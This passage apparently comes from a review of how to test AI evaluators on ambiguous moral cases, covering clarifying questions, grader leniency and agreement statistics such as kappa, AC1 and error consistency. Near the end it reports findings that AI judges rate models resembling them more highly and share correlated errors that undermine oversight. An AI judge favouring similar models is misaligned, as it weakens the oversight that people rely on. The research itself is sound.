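The answer to an open moral case may also depend on any of several facts. SpecBridge scores two interpretations and ignores any third, which is harmless when the goal is to measure whether both known interpretations appear. In Ruth's case, an evaluator might instead say that the answer depends on whether she had found Omar another driver. A tester whose answer key listed only what came up at home would mark that hedge wrong, so testers need a list of acceptable facts and a way to add to it.

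When the verdict depends on a contested value, the evaluator can pass the first two checks by naming the premise and saying what follows from accepting or rejecting it. The third check then tests only whether the evaluator can apply a rule, as with the hospital's policy.

### Generic and misdirected questions

A good clarifying question has to name the fact the answer depends on, so research on these questions gives some idea of how often models miss that fact. In an early study, *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether models' questions would help to resolve ambiguous requests. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked a helpful question about 50% of the time, and four smaller open models did so 23% to 36% of the time. The smaller models also tended to call most requests ambiguous, including clear ones.

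Zhang and colleagues then sorted 400 of ChatGPT's failures. In some, ChatGPT asked a clarifying question that was too vague. When given "What is the impact of being thrown?", where "thrown" could mean hurled through the air or confused, it replied, "Being thrown in what context or situation?" In others, it asked about the wrong thing. Given a request about the seeds of a plant with an invented name, it asked whether the user wanted the average mass or the mass of a particular seed. Questions about the wrong thing made up about half of the failures on requests that left out a detail such as a time or place.

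Those models are long out of date, but newer models still ask vague questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* gives a 2026 example from a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which had to find a company's operating loss carryforward in a table covering two years. A prompted version asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure. On the full set of such questions, the untrained model scored 0.31 out of 1 without asking and 0.18 when a prompt made it always ask first.

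The training method scores a question by how much the reply helps:

gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 60%, the gain is log 6, or about 1.8. A reply that only repeats the request has a gain of roughly zero, even if the question sounded sensible.

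This measure can still reward a vague question, because a helpful user who hears "Can you tell me more?" may volunteer that Ruth's son had collapsed. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* guards against this by revealing a hidden detail only when the model's question matches it, and deflecting irrelevant questions. A question can also be specific but ask for something the user can't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives the example of asking an ordinary software user about the internal state of a cache manager. In a moral case, "it depends on her true motives" has the same defect, because the tester may be unable to supply those motives and see whether the evaluator then commits to a judgment.

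### Whether asking changes the outcome

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RegretBench, which scores whole conversations. The model receives an ambiguous question and may ask up to five questions of a simulated user with one intended meaning. It earns 1 point for settling on that meaning, and loses points for the length of its output and for unhelpful steps, such as questions that don't bear on the ambiguity. Regret is the difference between the model's score and the score of a reference strategy that works from a list of the possible meanings.

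Two models with almost the same success rate could ask very different numbers of questions. GPT-4.1 found the right meaning 79.3% of the time with an average of 1.2 questions and scored 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout found it 79.5% of the time with 2.1 questions and scored 0.44. K2-Think V2 succeeded 74% of the time but scored −4.24, mostly because of the penalty for length. Ta and colleagues present it as a case of high accuracy with a poor strategy for asking, and it did ask about four questions per conversation. But the total score depends as much on how much a model writes as on whether its questions were useful.

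A better measure of usefulness compares each model with the best strategy that answers immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, achieving on average about 44% of the improvement that the reference strategy got from asking. Several models achieved less than 10%, so their questions brought little net benefit.

RegretBench can't detect blanket hedging, because Ta and colleagues kept only questions that need clarification.

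### Who decides whether the fact is the right one

The first check needs a grader, and a lenient grader, like a careless reader, could accept "the circumstances" because the phrase does include what came up at Ruth's home. In SpecBridge, programs score the queries, but another model, Claude Opus 5.5, grades whether a response names the choice. It credited 96% to 100% of the responses that returned both interpretations, so it rarely overlooked a choice in those. This doesn't show how often it accepted a vague warning.

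Ta and colleagues' system matches each question to a fixed list of details that distinguish the possible meanings, and treats anything else as unsupported, instead of asking a model for a general opinion of the question. They acknowledge that it sometimes rejects a useful question. Other scoring methods ignore the wording. Saparina and Lapata's training method, for instance, needs no labels for the interpretations that a model writes, so an empty description like "the question is ambiguous" could accompany a correct answer without penalty.

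A tester can measure a grader's leniency by planting generic hedges among the real ones. Suppose the grader accepts a share *s* of hedges that do name the deciding fact and a share *g* of those that don't. If an evaluator names the fact in a share *n* of its hedges, then

measured naming rate = *sn* + *g*(1 − *n*)

With *s* at 0.95 and *g* at 0.30, an evaluator that never names the fact would appear to name it in 30% of its hedges, and one that names it in half would appear to name it in 62.5%. The tester can solve the equation for *n* if the planted hedges resemble the ones evaluators write.

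Another approach is to hide the item from the grader. The grader sees only the hedge and four facts, one of which is the deciding fact, and has to pick the one the hedge refers to. If the hedge is "It depends on the circumstances", the grader can only guess, so it should be right about 25% of the time. The three decoys should come from the same story as the deciding fact. Otherwise the grader could pick the right fact just because the hedge mentions Ruth and Omar.

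When an evaluator names a fact that isn't in the key, the tester can check whether the verdict depends on it. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, but "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome and Italy are both right. Similarly, a fact decides a case only if changing it leads to conflicting verdicts. If an evaluator says that Ruth's case depends on whether Omar could get a taxi, the tester can write one version in which he could and another in which he couldn't, leave Ruth's reason vague in both, and show them to different raters. If most raters still accept both verdicts in each version, the taxi doesn't decide the case. If they excuse her when there was a taxi and blame her when there wasn't, the evaluator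 has found a deciding fact that the tester missed, and the key needs changing.

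## What blanket hedging does to agreement between evaluators

When evaluators confidently agree on an item with no clear answer, their agreement can point to a shared bias. A panel whose members all answer "it depends" doesn't raise that suspicion, even if they share only a habit of hedging. The agreement rate can't show whether they recognized the ambiguity or hedged out of habit, because two evaluators that hedge on nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance.

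### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for coincidental agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two evaluators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they answered independently at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when Pₒ equals Pₑ. To study hedging, a tester can count two evaluators as agreeing when both hedge or both commit, even if they commit to different verdicts.

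Suppose two pairs of evaluators take a test with 100 open and 100 clear items. In the blanket pair, each evaluator hedges on a random 90% of all 200 items. In the selective pair, each evaluator hedges on 90% of the open items and 10% of the clear ones, and the two evaluators make their mistakes independently.

| | Blanket pair | Selective pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both hedge | 162 items | 82 items |
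| Both commit | 2 items | 82 items |
| Only one hedges | 36 items | 36 items |
| Agreement (Pₒ) | 82% | 82% |
| Expected agreement (Pₑ) | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on open items only | 82% | 82% |

The blanket pair agrees exactly as often as independence predicts. Each member of the selective pair hedges on half of the 200 items, so independent evaluators with the same rates would agree on 50%, and the selective pair's kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64. On the open items alone, each pair agrees 82% of the time with a kappa of 0, and no other statistic could distinguish the pairs because they behave identically there.

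If two evaluators are independent within each class, kappa depends on their discrimination scores, J₁ and J₂, and on the share of open items, π:

κ = 2π(1 − π)J₁J₂/(1 − Pₑ)

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, two evaluators that hedged mostly on the wrong items, 10% of the open ones and 90% of the clear ones, would also have a kappa of 0.64. A tester therefore needs each evaluator's J as well as kappa.

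The formula also helps interpret the test on Arctic science, where some questions have no valid answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* reports that removing the right answer raised the abstention rates of eight models by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, or about 5 on average. Two models with a J of 0.05 and middling abstention rates would get a kappa below 0.01 from noticing missing answers. If they agreed much more than that about when to abstain, they would have to be responding to something else, such as topic or difficulty.

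### When nearly all the responses are the same

Kappa can be low even for two good evaluators. If 95% of the items were open, the selective pair would still agree on 82% of all items, but each evaluator would hedge on 86% of them. Expected agreement would rise to 76% and kappa would fall to 0.25, although neither evaluator had changed. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes the same problem in tests where one label dominates, and credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with identifying it in 1990.

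If one evaluator gives the same response to every item and the other varies, kappa is exactly 0. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, two human annotators checked samples of the system's output, most of which was correct. Kappa was 0.000 on the subsets where one of them chose the majority label every time. That annotator may have been right every time, but a program that always prints one label would get the same kappa. If both evaluators always hedge, the expected agreement Pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined.

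Some researchers therefore use other measures. When Zhao and colleagues had human annotators check their pairs of answers, they expected most pairs in each set to get the same label, so they reported raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. That makes sense for checking labels, but neither PABAK nor AC1 is suitable for detecting blanket hedging. With two categories, PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1, which is 0.64 for both the blanket and the selective pair. AC1 replaces Pₑ with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average hedging rate. It gives the blanket pair 0.78 and the selective pair 0.64, so it wrongly ranks the blanket pair higher. Two copies of a program that always prints "it depends" would score 1 on both measures.

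*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that "chance" agreement always depends on an assumption about how raters would otherwise label the items. It cites Vach and Gerke's argument that switching from kappa to AC1 changes what the statistic measures and doesn't fix kappa. For hedging, the simpler remedy is to use equal numbers of open and clear items.

### Agreement that comes from a shared cue

Suppose the word "something" appears in 90% of the open items and 10% of the clear ones, and two evaluators hedge exactly when they see it. Each has a J of 0.8, the same as each evaluator in the selective pair, but they agree on every item, so their kappa is 1. Judged by kappa, they look better than the selective pair, although neither has considered what the verdict depends on.

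Calculating kappa separately for open and clear items can reveal the problem. Within each class, kappa is 0 for the selective pair and 1 for the pair that follows the word. A high value within a class can also have a harmless cause, since some open items are more obviously open than others and good evaluators may both hedge on those. Look-alike items help distinguish the two explanations, because evaluators that rely on the word will make the same false hedges.

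A tester can also use statistics to check for cues that nobody thought to plant. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a model's confidence to predict when it would abstain, and included ten numbers summarising each question's content in case the model was reacting to the topic or type of question. A tester could use the same numbers to estimate how much of two evaluators' shared hedging the subject matter explains.

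Shared instructions are another source of agreement. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judges scored the work of 32 models. They ranked the models almost identically (correlation of 0.99) but agreed less about individual answers (0.72). Just sharing the structure of a scoring rubric restored 62% of their total agreement. Adding expert knowledge to the rubrics raised agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic subjects. It lowered agreement in subjective areas, which the paper attributes to real differences in values. If that is right, better analysis of open items may make evaluators agree less.

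Comparing the deciding facts that evaluators cite gives more information than comparing their hedges. Two evaluators might both hedge on whether Ruth was wrong to cancel Omar's lift. Their agreement means little if one cites what came up at home and the other cites cultural differences. If both cite what came up at home, they are more likely to have found the same gap.

Even then, the tester needs a baseline, because evaluators may often cite the same facts anyway. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges which of two answers was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, pairs agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different ones. Those figures cover only definite judgments that stayed the same when the answers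 swapped places, so they probably overstate agreement in general. But they show that two judges can describe a case in much the same way and still reach different verdicts.

The tester could get a baseline by shuffling the cases, comparing the fact one evaluator cites for Ruth's case with the fact another cites for a different broken promise. If the two match about as often as facts cited for the same case, the evaluators are probably repeating a stock consideration such as "her motives". The evaluators shouldn't do the matching themselves, because *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to rate another model's reasoning as highly similar to their own.

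### Shared abstentions among rubric judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, 2026) gives some data on shared abstentions. Its judges abstained mainly when asked how well a chatbot had recovered from an error. On the 25 dialogues with that question, Jev Choice, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, answered N/A 17 times. The table compares it with three language models, using overlaps and kappas calculated from the study's published counts and overlap scores.

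| Judge | N/A answers on this question | Shared with Jev Choice | Kappa, this question | Kappa, all questions about the dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 | 13 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The judges abstained on many of the same cases. But kappa is much higher across all the questions than within this one, because they abstained on this question and almost nowhere else. Much of their agreement therefore came from abstaining on the same question, and less from choosing the same dialogues within it.

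As a reference from outside the panel, five people rated each dialogue, with the option to answer N/A. Jev Choice abstained on all seven dialogues where at least two people answered N/A, on seven of the eight where one did, and on three of the ten where none did. This fits the Spearman correlation of 0.62, mentioned earlier, between Jev Choice's probability for N/A and the number of people who chose N/A.

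With only 25 dialogues, a rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.3 to 0.8. The association is probably real, but it could be weak or strong. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, had a correlation of 0.65. This adds little evidence because it judged the same dialogues against the same human answers. Both figures are for classifiers, so they don't show whether the three language models' abstentions followed human opinion as closely.

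The sample also covers only one kind of abstention. Most people who answered N/A noted that the chatbot had made no error, so the question didn't apply. This differs from abstaining because two verdicts are defensible. Jev Choice abstained selectively but judged the remaining eight dialogues poorly, answering "No" each time when the human label was different.

On two other sets of questions, totaling 1,225 items, the judges could answer that they were unable to assess an item, but they were instructed to do so rarely. None ever did. Their perfect agreement about not abstaining may be due entirely to that instruction.

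An outside reference matters most for subjective questions. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five AI judges with three people on questions about culture. When the judges rated task quality, their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another. On two subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

### Similarity between errors

A tester who knows which items are open can compare evaluators' errors instead of their responses. Error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition, uses the same formula as kappa but counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. For hedging, the errors are giving a verdict on an open item and hedging on a clear one.

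Measuring error consistency reverses the results for the two pairs. Each member of the blanket pair is right on half of the items, so independent errors would produce 50% agreement. The actual agreement is 82%, for an error consistency of 0.64. Each member of the selective pair is right on 90%, so independent errors would produce the 82% agreement observed, and error consistency is 0. The blanket hedgers share their failures on the clear items, and the selective evaluators fail on different items.

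Correlated errors reduce the value of a large panel. With k judges and an average correlation of r between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

k/[1 + (k − 1)r]

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Ten evaluators like those in the blanket pair would be worth 1.5, and ten like those in the selective pair would be worth the full ten. Applying the formula to their hedges instead of their errors would swap those two numbers.

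*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. To estimate chance agreement, CAPA assumes that each model gives the right option its average probability of being correct and divides the rest evenly among the wrong options.

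CAPA doesn't treat hedges differently from other answers. A tester could add "it depends" as an option and mark it right on open items and wrong on clear ones. If the only options are to hedge or commit, and the models' probabilities are unavailable, CAPA equals error consistency and gives the same 0.64 and 0. If the options are "yes", "no" and "it depends", CAPA's assumption about wrong answers doesn't hold for blanket hedgers. Goel and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the options in a multiple-choice test can appear in any order, so "option A" has no fixed meaning. But "it depends" means the same thing on every item, and a blanket hedger's errors on clear items all fall on that option. The blanket pair's score would rise to about 0.71 even though the pair hedged just as often, assuming that its verdicts are right on clear items and evenly split on open ones. CAPA also can't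 be calculated for disputed items until somebody decides which option is correct.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In a separate experiment, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. These tests used questions with one right answer and no option to hedge, so they don't show whether more capable models also tend to hedge on the same items.
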